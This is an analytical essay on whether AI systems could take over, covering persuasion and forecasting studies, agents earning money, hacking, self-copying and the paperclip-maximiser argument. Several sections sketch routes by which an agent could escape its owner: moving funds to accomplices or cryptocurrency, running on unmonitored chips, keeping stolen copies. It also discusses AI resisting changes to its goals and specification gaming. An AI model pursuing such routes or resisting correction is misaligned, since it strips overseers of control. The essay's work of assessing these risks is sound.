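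However, the conquerors began with things an AI would still have to get, such as bodies, weapons and a kingdom that sent more ships. These cases are also famous because the small force won. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and much the same kind of weapons as Cortés. He found no ally like Tlaxcala there, and only four members of the expedition reached Mexico City. Kokotajlo's cases show that a small force with a modest lead can take over a large society. To know how likely that is, we would also need to count the expeditions that failed.

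## Whether AI can out-persuade and out-predict people

Cortés and Narváez landed with similar weapons, but only Cortés found powerful allies. An AI that wanted power would depend on allies even more, because it would start without a body or soldiers. It would have to persuade people to help it and predict which of its plans were likely to work.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

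Both predictions rest on their view that luck limits how well anyone can do and that trained people are already near that limit, which would leave little room for a more capable machine to do better. They call the error that nobody can remove "irreducible error".

The AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason to think they lie at the human level. The best person in a city of a million is usually better at a given skill than the best person in a village of a hundred, so the human record depends partly on how many people have tried. People also keep improving on past records. In 1980 the best known forecasters would have been professional pundits. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", a small group who consistently predicted better than others, and teams of them with statistical tools later did even better. The project adds that evolution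 never selected anyone for accuracy in forecasting contests.

The AI Futures Project compares Narayanan and Kapoor to someone who learns that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concludes that nothing can go faster, though cars do. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks the limit is exactly at the human level, but Narayanan and Kapoor need only say that there isn't much room above it. Some tasks do have a limit that machines can't pass. For example, no machine will ever call fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time. The project concedes that forecasting may be one of the skills with little room left. Finding out how much better than people AI can get at forecasting and persuasion will require contests between them.

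### Opinions, money and passwords

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions, which are easier to change than behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise one evaluation of language models, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, for this reason. In some of its tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to a model. In others, the model tried to persuade them to make a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. But people often give to charity anyway, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't think such a test shows whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

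An AI that can shift people's views on rail fares by ten points in a survey might still never persuade anyone to give it a server password. Changing a survey answer has no consequences for the respondent, but an engineer who hands over a password could be fired the same day, and so has a strong reason to ask a colleague first. Even if the engineer agrees, a security system may still block the AI.

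Even opinions that people have little stake in can matter for power. A voter gives up almost nothing by voting, so an AI that was good only at changing opinions might be very useful to a political party.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with some of the best human persuaders they could recruit. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The discussions typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

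Every group of human persuaders except the random online workers competed for a top prize of £1,000, which gave them good reason to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the topics.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
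|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 7 days' notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, using the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool showed debaters how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately across the first two experiments, and no human persuader matched the AI.

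Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as a debater, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the more claims a group made, the more it changed people's minds.

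This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote that "speed limitations are irrelevant in most areas" and gave chess as an exception. Persuasion by text turns out to be another. They did say it was unclear how much allowance their prediction should make for minor human limitations such as limited patience, and they could count slow typing as one of these. But an AI trying to persuade someone in real life would have no reason to slow down. (A website could force it to, by limiting the length and frequency of messages, which might be a useful defence.)

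False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Whether people thought a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. This is worrying because Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards include people who audit AI systems. Auditors can't ignore everything a system writes, and would have to check a great many claims. But they would be specialists with time to check, whereas these participants were members of the public in a short conversation.

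The changes in opinion had mostly worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An AI that needed lasting support would therefore have to keep talking to people, which would be much easier for a chatbot they used every day than for one they had used only once.

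### When people give something up

Nobody in those three experiments gave up anything of value. In the fourth, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

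The experiment shows that AI can beat professionals at getting people to act, which goes further than changing their opinions. But it has the same weakness as the £20 test, with a twentieth of the money at stake, because giving 21 pence to a children's charity hardly goes against the giver's own interests.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) comes closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. People in an online experiment chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. A chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot had just as much influence when people were told it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive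 also steered people towards the fund they were promoting, but significantly less effectively.

People who choose the worse fund act against their interests, but only because somebody misled them about which fund is better. Narayanan and Kapoor could say they meant something harder, such as getting people to do what they know will harm them. But con artists rarely attempt that. They persuade their victims that the investment is sound or that the caller works for the bank. An AI trying to get money or passwords would presumably do the same, so an experiment on misleading people is more relevant.

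The prediction about persuasion looks doubtful at the end of 2026. It assumed that trained people are near the limit of persuasion, and in text conversations they evidently are not. The prediction could still hold where the stakes are high. Choosing a virtual fund in an online experiment is very different from investing one's savings, and Greubel and colleagues gave their human advisers an incentive rather than training. No result here shows an AI beating a skilled fraudster at getting someone to hand over a house or betray an employer.

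Even a very persuasive AI needs people to listen. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants had agreed to take part in a study, and that it is hard to hold a stranger's attention for 14 minutes outside one. Friends, doctors and colleagues can also draw on relationships that the persuaders in the study lacked.

The power that comes from persuasion also doesn't necessarily go to the AI. A campaign that rents a persuasive model gains influence for its candidate, and the company that owns the model gains some too, because it can decide which positions the model will argue for. To gain power itself, the AI would have to use its conversations with people for its own ends without its owner noticing or minding.

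### How to score a forecast

Forecasting is easier to judge than persuasion because everyone eventually finds out what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a government will lose an election:

If it loses: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

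If it wins: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The score also shows what irreducible error means. Let p be the chance of the event given everything anyone could know beforehand, and let q be the forecast. On average:

Expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If p is 70%, the first part is 0.21, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second part is 0.01 for the forecaster who said 80% and zero for a perfect one, so a perfect forecast would improve the average score only from 0.22 to 0.21. If most geopolitical questions are like this one, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is little left to gain.

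But p depends on what forecasters can find out. If a local newspaper has just published a reliable poll, someone who reads it might correctly raise their forecast from 70% to 95%, and the error that looked irreducible falls from 0.21 to about 0.05. A machine that can read a thousand documents in every language may therefore be able to reduce errors that a person with an evening to spend on the question cannot.

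Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks this is AI's main advantage. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes how he changed his mind. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it watched Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He says a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He now thinks judgement matters less than he once believed, because people often use it when they don't have time for the analysis.

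### AI against the best forecasters

A fair forecasting contest between AI and people needs questions whose answers nobody knows yet. If researchers test a model on past events, the answers may have been in its training data or may turn up in its searches. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of work by the forecasting website Metaculus and others, casts doubt on several early claims that AI had matched superforecasters.

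ForecastBench avoids the problem by using questions about future events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters. A forecaster would get roughly those scores by always giving the actual outcome a probability of 68% and 72%, respectively. The institute expected models to match superforecasters in late 2026.

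They seem to have done so a little early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some ForecastBench questions ask how data such as share prices will change, and these suit machines well. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often need judgement about one-off events. A system from Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters on these too.

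Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out that in April superforecasters were still well ahead on market questions, by 80.3 to 75.8. Cassi's result has weakened that objection. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the better objection that the human forecasts date from 2024. The benchmark estimates how those forecasters would do on today's questions, and the estimate becomes less reliable every month. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

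In Metaculus's spring 2026 forecasting tournament, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public by a certain date. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The tournament combined each side's predictions into a team forecast and compared the teams on each question, with zero meaning a tie and a negative score meaning the bots did worse. The bots scored −1.25, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

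In the newest results, the bots scored −0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals were still ahead, but by so little that chance could easily explain the lead. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring.

*AI forecasting in 2026* notes that top forecasters also use language models, and cites a study of 991 people in which an AI assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. The tournament is therefore probably closer to a test of AI alone against people with AI, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, and AI alone has roughly drawn level.

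### Whether AI will pull ahead

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, since matching the best people is not meaningfully outperforming them. But the bots closed nearly all of a large gap in about a year, and the prediction will keep holding only if they now stop improving. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, Alexander calls this a "great test case". If AI reaches the level of the best people and stays there, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research as well. If it improves past that level, he thinks people should expect the same in other skills. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and to know decisively within two.

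The last two tournaments don't show whether the bots have nearly reached a ceiling. The bots gained about one point between the two, which is consistent with a ceiling but also well within the range of chance, so they could still be improving quickly.

Prediction markets offer some evidence of a ceiling on forecasting accuracy. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), examined the market questions on ForecastBench, where forecasters are given the current market price. None of the 527 forecasters tested, human and AI, did reliably better than simply copying that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Perhaps the price already reflects nearly everything anyone can know, in which case two good forecasters will tie because neither can improve on it.

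On the other hand, the founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Nobody could do that by copying prices. Alexander believes the story and thinks speed explains much of the gain. A person may need hours to find a badly priced market and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, while an AI can go through hundreds of markets a week. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the system had taken most of the easy profits and competitors had arrived.

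As with persuasion, an AI can gain a good deal from forecasting without having deeper insight than the best people. One forecast that Alexander commissioned took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. Most governments pay for a good forecast only on special occasions. At $8 each, an AI agent could buy one for every small decision it made, although anyone else could buy the same forecasts at that price.

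### Planning years ahead

Taking over a country would presumably require more than forecasting the next few months. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that greater intelligence helps much less with long-range strategy than with work people can check straight away. People can judge an engineer's bridge design today, but nobody knows how good a chief executive's ten-year strategy is until the company has tried it.

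Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. The second firm's strategy might resemble a queen sacrifice in chess that can be explained only by an enormous tree of possible replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies work outside games, because large numbers of people interact in ways that nobody can predict, so elaborate plans soon fail. If they are right, the firm with a human in charge gets nearly all the benefit of AI from its engineers and advisers.

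The mathematics of chaotic systems supports part of this. If small errors in a forecast double at a steady rate, then:

Useful range of forecast = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

Suppose the errors in a forecast double every month, and the forecast becomes useless once they have grown about a thousandfold. That takes ten doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten months. An AI with starting information a thousand times more accurate would gain only ten more months. Errors in political forecasts don't grow this regularly, but the example shows how a huge advantage in information can bring a modest advantage in foresight.

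The weak point in this argument is the assumption that gaining power takes a long, intricate plan. Cortés couldn't have foreseen the smallpox epidemic, but he was in a position to take advantage of it. Someone who can't predict the future can still gather money and allies, which are useful in most futures, and act quickly when an opportunity appears. The Kalshi system made its $2 million from many short-term bets, and that money could pay for long-term projects. An unpredictable world may therefore favour whoever reacts fastest, which could well be an AI.

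Barak and Edelman would answer that people with AI tools could react just as fast. That is reasonable if people let their tools act without waiting for approval, but they would then have less control. The argument also depends on the tools acting in their users' interests. Barak and Edelman hope to ensure this by building tools with only short-term goals, which would rule out the goal of taking over the world.

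They also think a sensible board wouldn't trust an AI chief executive blindly, since people can't even agree on how good human chief executives are. But the board wouldn't need to trust the AI blindly if it first ran one small division profitably for several years. The board could then promote it for the same reasons it promotes people.

None of the forecasting results tests their claim about strategy. The questions in the spring tournament all resolved within about five months, and Alexander himself is unsure whether AI forecasters beat thoughtful people on questions about whole societies over decades. He asked two of them for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which his movement is working for. They answered 1% and 2.2%, and he decided that they were probably not good at this kind of question.

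## Whether an AI agent could get money, computers and physical means

An AI agent that argues and forecasts well still needs a computer to run on and somebody to pay for it. The law doesn't treat it as a person, so it can't own money, sign a lease or rent a server in its own name. It has to get these things through people who can, or steal them. Many owners willingly give agents access, as customers do when they connect their bank cards to Muse or Dots. An agent seeking power that nobody meant to give it would need more than this access, and different people could block it from getting each resource.

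### Paid work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much freelance computer work AI agents can do to a professional standard. To build it, the researchers hired 358 experienced freelancers, bought samples of their past work and added a few projects from elsewhere. They removed unsuitable projects, which left 240 in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Each project consists of the client's instructions, any files the client supplied and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

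The agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional. Human judges compare the two pieces of work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good. One project is to make a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and another is to make a one-minute cartoon advertising a tree-care company.

In October 2025 the best agent produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better equipment explains some of the rise. In the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI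 that criticised its work as a demanding client would.

A rough calculation shows what the higher rate could mean for an agent's finances. The July tests allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. Suppose an agent spent all of that on each of 100 projects, and clients paid the average price for whatever they accepted:

At 15.8%: 15.8 × $633 − 100 × $150 ≈ −$5,000

At 41.3%: 41.3 × $633 − 100 × $150 ≈ +$11,000

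On these assumptions, the work went from losing money to making money in about four months. The calculation assumes that agents do as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. That is plausible, because the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. It also assumes that Fable 5.2 needs no more budget than Fable 5, and that prices would hold once thousands of agents offered the same work, though they would surely fall.

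The index leaves out much of what a freelancer does. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with people, and the agent never has to find a client. Freelance websites and banks also check their customers' identities, so a person would have to let the agent use theirs. An agent can't easily tell when its own work is good enough, either. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its actual 3D model was crude. Ordinary jobs may be even harder. Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own office, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

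### Running a shop

A shopkeeper has to attract customers, bargain with them and keep the takings, none of which the index tests. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent promised only to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and staff repeatedly talked it into discounts.

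The shop did better with newer models and better tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), it had largely stopped having loss-making weeks by December 2025. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. It also helped that the staff had grown tired of pressing it for deals. People still approved its purchases, delivered the goods and stocked the shelves.

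Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated the version in their newsroom into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An agent that strangers can talk out of its possessions will struggle to build up wealth, even if it is good at earning money.

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to real shops in rented premises. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes how an agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. A second agent, Mona, got a café in Stockholm and a budget of $21,000. Mona set up the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained permits for outdoor tables. But by mid-May Mona had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, some of it on 3,000 rubber gloves and on tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used (Landymore,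 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Andon Labs hoped that the high spending was mostly setup costs.

AI agents running shops and cafés still struggle to make a profit. In September, Slashdot described the San Francisco store in a headline as "losing money fast". In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days.

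Two failing shops are weak evidence about AI in general. Many people lose money on cafés, and nobody ran a similar café with a human manager for comparison. But the trials suggest that AI agents' skill at finishing well-described jobs, which is improving very fast, doesn't automatically make them good at running a business.

### Earning and owning

Luna told an interviewer from Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market," but it only operates the store. Andon Labs signed the lease, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, and any profits would belong to the company. Andon Labs also has the final say over staff. When one employee turned up late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

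The results on paid work therefore measure how much money agents can make for their owners. An agent with a large budget has some power because it decides who gets the money, but the owner can quickly take the budget away. To keep money against the owner's wishes, the agent would have to move it somewhere else. If it used an accomplice's bank account, the accomplice could keep the money. Cryptocurrency would give the agent something closer to ownership, because anyone who knows the secret key can spend the coins, including an agent. It would still need to find landlords and suppliers who accept such coins and don't ask who is paying.

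### Computers

An agent that had lost or escaped its sponsor would have to rent computers or break into someone else's. At least one agent is far from earning enough to cover its own costs. Running Mona, the agent that manages the Stockholm café, costs as much as the café's entire revenue or more on many days, according to Tuutti.

Renting computers also requires an identity. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which tests the separate skills an AI would need to copy itself and keep the copies running. The best models of the time could set up rented machines and copy a model's files out of a weakly protected system, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that companies run on new customers and to keep copies running for long. Models have improved a great deal since then.

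Computer break-ins by AI agents have become a more serious possibility. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model called Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing its skill at hacking. By June the company was selling a model of the same class to the public, with extra safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

Breaking into a computer usually involves finding a flaw in its software and then exploiting it to get in. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear how much practical difference Mythos made to finding flaws. If the earlier trend held, ordinary progress would have brought the same skill at exploiting them by November 2026.

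Breaking into a computer is easier for an AI agent than running on it. A leading model needs specialised chips that ordinary office machines lack, and most of those chips are in data centres whose owners monitor their use. Those owners can also use the same models to find and fix their own security flaws first, which was Anthropic's reason for giving some organisations early access. But defenders have to protect every machine, because an escaped agent needs only a few unmonitored ones.

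The developer can also switch a model off for everyone. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch and later restored it. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes such withdrawals to government directives. So a government and a company together can already stop a leading model, at least on the computers the company controls. They couldn't recall stolen copies, or a model whose files the developer had published for download.

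### Electricity, chip plants and hands

A few hidden copies would need very little electricity. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and on Karnofsky's assumptions it could run ten copies, so each would use about 70 watts, less than an old-fashioned light bulb. A thousand copies would need 70 kilowatts, which many office buildings could supply. But the 300 million copies that Karnofsky imagined would need:

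300,000,000 × 70 watts = 21 gigawatts

That is the output of about twenty large nuclear reactors, not counting cooling. Newer chips do more work per watt, but the companies that run the grid would easily notice an AI population near this scale and could cut off its power.

Chips are harder to replace than electricity. Most advanced chips come from a single company, TSMC, whose main plants are in Taiwan. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and both companies have long chains of suppliers. An AI that seized a data centre could run for years on the chips already there, but as they wore out it would need people at all these companies to keep working to supply new ones.

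An AI can hire people to do smaller physical jobs. Mona's baristas take instructions over Slack, as they might from a human boss at head office. They could resign, and would presumably refuse a plainly criminal order, but workers often can't see what their work is for. Most people on the Manhattan Project didn't know they were helping to build a bomb. Not having a body therefore limits an AI less than it first appears, as long as the AI has money and a person or company to employ people on its behalf.

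Robots would matter because, unlike human workers, they can't refuse orders or resign. The International Federation of Robotics counted fewer than five million industrial robots worldwide at the end of 2024, while there were more than three billion human workers. Most of those robots are arms that repeat one task in one factory. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 made substantial progress on robotics tests and designed three working electronic devices from scratch, so robot software may improve quickly. But the robots still have to be made in factories that people build and repair. Robots would end an AI agent's dependence on people only once they could maintain power stations, chip plants and one another.

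Until then, an AI that exterminated humanity would cut off its own supplies. That dependence protects people much less against domination than against extermination. Human rulers have always depended on the people who grow their food, and it hasn't stopped them from ruling.

### Gans's model of stronger helpers

An AI with few resources of its own might build other AIs to get more. The economist Joshua Gans (2018) argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that a clever AI would find this too risky. He starts from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's idea of a "jungle" economy, in which people get goods by strength instead of trade. Every person has a strength s between 0 and 1, and anyone can take everything that a weaker person owns. Taking things uses up no resources, and nobody can form an alliance. If an AI is stronger than everyone and always has a use for more,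 it ends up with everything.

A new AI starts with a strength of 0, however, and has to spend resources to become stronger. If f(s) is what a person of strength s owns, and c(y) is the cost of reaching strength y, the AI chooses y to make this as large as possible:

Resources left over = ∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI keeps getting stronger as long as the next person it could take from owns more than the extra strength costs. Suppose everyone owns the same amount, so that f(s) = 1, and becoming stronger than a share y of humanity costs y². The AI is left with y − y², which is greatest at y = 1/2, so it stops once it is stronger than half of humanity. If strength costs only a third as much, the marginal cost rises to only 2/3 at y = 1, which is still less than the marginal gain of 1, so the AI takes everything.

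The AI can also use only the resources it has already taken for each step, so the first step must require none. Gans notes that philosophers usually rely on persuasion or trade to get the AI started. The Stockholm café is still at about this stage, spending the money that someone else provided to start it.

Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and gaining power takes a specialist in gaining power. Such a helper creates a control problem for its builder if three things are true:

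1. The helper and the builder want different things.
2. The helper wants more than the builder, and everyone no stronger than the builder, own between them.
3. The helper is stronger than the builder.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers building a power specialist. All three conditions hold, so the specialist would take the maximiser's resources along with everyone else's, and the maximiser would make no paperclips. Without the specialist it would make at least some, so it never builds one. It can safely build research helpers, because they don't gather power themselves and have the same reason not to build something that does. The maximiser therefore stays weak and has to trade for what it needs.

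The maximiser could try ordering the specialist to hand over everything it seized. Gans answers that the specialist could never be completely certain its job was done, so it would keep gathering power in case it needed more. People have the same trouble writing safe instructions for an AI, and Gans sees no reason to think an AI would find it easier.

The argument fails if the helper has the same goal as its builder, as an exact copy would. If an AI's goal is for the world to contain more paperclips, its copy has that goal too, so the first condition doesn't hold and neither is a threat to the other. Gans accepts a related exception, an AI that can improve itself without changing its goal, and says that the paper can't settle whether such an AI is possible.

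However, copies don't always share aims. Two copies that each wanted money for themselves would be rivals, and companies give different copies different instructions. Project Vend offers a small example of how copies might interact. For part of the experiment, Anthropic gave the shop agent an AI boss, running on the same underlying model, to impose discipline. The boss approved about eight times as many requests for leniency toward customers as it refused. Anthropic thinks this was because the boss had many of the same blind spots as the agent. Copies may therefore agree easily and miss one another's mistakes, so a trick that worked on one might work on all.

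Copying also gives an AI more agents without making any of them more capable. To get a more capable ally, it would probably have to train a new system, and it couldn't be sure what goals that system would have. Gans's argument that this risk would deter an AI is strongest here, but the same reasoning may also imply that people wouldn't build more capable AI. People know about the control problem and are building it anyway, partly because they expect their rivals to. An AI that had rivals, or expected its owner to replace it soon, might take the same risk.

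The ban on alliances is the least realistic part of the model. It makes conquest too easy, because real people can combine against someone stronger than any one of them. But it also makes conquest too hard for an AI, because it rules out help from a person with a bank account, who would be the AI's most useful ally at the start.

### Which limit is tightest

The lack of physical means limits agents most today. An agent can already hire a barista, but none could keep a chip plant or a power grid running without the consent of thousands of people, and no measurement so far suggests that this will change within a year or two. The limit on earning is easing fastest. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. At first, nearly all the money agents earn will go to their owners. But owners whose agents make a profit have good reason to give them bigger budgets,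 and they don't need permission from a landlord, bank or government to do so.

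## The paperclip maximiser and over-literal instructions

An owner who gives an agent a bigger budget also has to tell it what to do with the money. The most famous story about AI risk, as people usually tell it, seems to be a warning about this step. Somebody orders a machine to make paperclips, and the machine takes the order literally and turns everyone into paperclips. Many people find this silly, because a machine clever enough to conquer the world would surely understand what its owner wanted. They are largely right about this version, but in the one that Bostrom first published, nobody gives the machine an order.

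### What Bostrom wrote

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, uses paperclips to show that a machine's motives needn't resemble a person's. People are rarely willing slaves, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its top goal, with no wish to rebel. It could also have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. He suggests this might happen if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing the goal system. The machine could then turn the Earth into paperclip factories, followed by more and more of space.

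The machine would also resist changes to its goal, because it judges every option by the goal it has now. If it started wanting something else, there would be fewer paperclips. Bostrom points out that the same reasoning would keep a friendly machine friendly, since a true friend wouldn't choose to become someone who wants to hurt you.

In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the AI manages a factory, and its final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom argues that asking for exactly a million would not stop it from using up the Earth's resources, because it could never be completely certain that it had made a million good ones. If it were 99.9999% sure, counting them again would still raise its chance of success slightly, and it would have no other use for the resources.

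The reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that maximising paperclips is a very unlikely goal in practice and has little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The example therefore isolates the claim that a highly intelligent agent could want something people find worthless. The fact that no sensible company would order endless paperclips doesn't refute that claim.

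### Three explanations for the same disaster

The story leaves room for three quite different explanations of what went wrong:

1. The AI misunderstands an order. Its owner wants some paperclips, and it wrongly believes the owner wants as many as physically possible.
2. The AI follows the letter. It knows what its owner wants, but its designers built it to maximise a number, and the number counts only paperclips.
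3. The AI has a stray goal. Nobody asked for endless paperclips, even by accident. Training rewarded good behaviour, and the system came out wanting something that had merely gone along with good behaviour during training.

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a device, the Outcome Pump, that follows instructions literally. It keeps resetting time until an outcome the user has defined comes about. A user who wants to save their elderly mother from a burning building defines success as her getting far from its centre. An explosion that throws her out would meet that definition. The device also has a button for users who regret their wish, and it avoids any future in which somebody presses it. A burning beam that falls on the user first would also prevent the press. The device takes no account of what the user means, so these failures are not misunderstandings.

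Bostrom's 2003 version fits this explanation best, since the programmers gave the machine the wrong goal. Bostrom doesn't assume that the machine is bad at understanding people. He even suggests asking a superintelligence to work out the "real intention" behind a badly worded request. Yudkowsky, who was also using paperclips as an example in 2003, has since said he meant something closer to a stray goal. He was imagining a machine that ends up valuing a tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip.

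### The common-sense objection

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible". A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and people would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try AI in minor jobs first, so they think a system without common sense would never reach the important ones.

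Systems that learn to maximise a single score over a long period are notorious for specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of an objective while missing its purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor think that in open-ended situations these systems will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous".

An agent acting alone would also need common sense at every step towards power. To rent an office, for example, it would have to understand that a landlord who says "give me a minute" doesn't mean exactly sixty seconds, and that one who asks whether the business is "quiet" is asking about noise, not sales. To persuade or deceive the landlord, it would have to work out what the landlord believes, wants and suspects. An agent that can do all this can also work out that someone who asks it to get paperclips doesn't want it to steal them.

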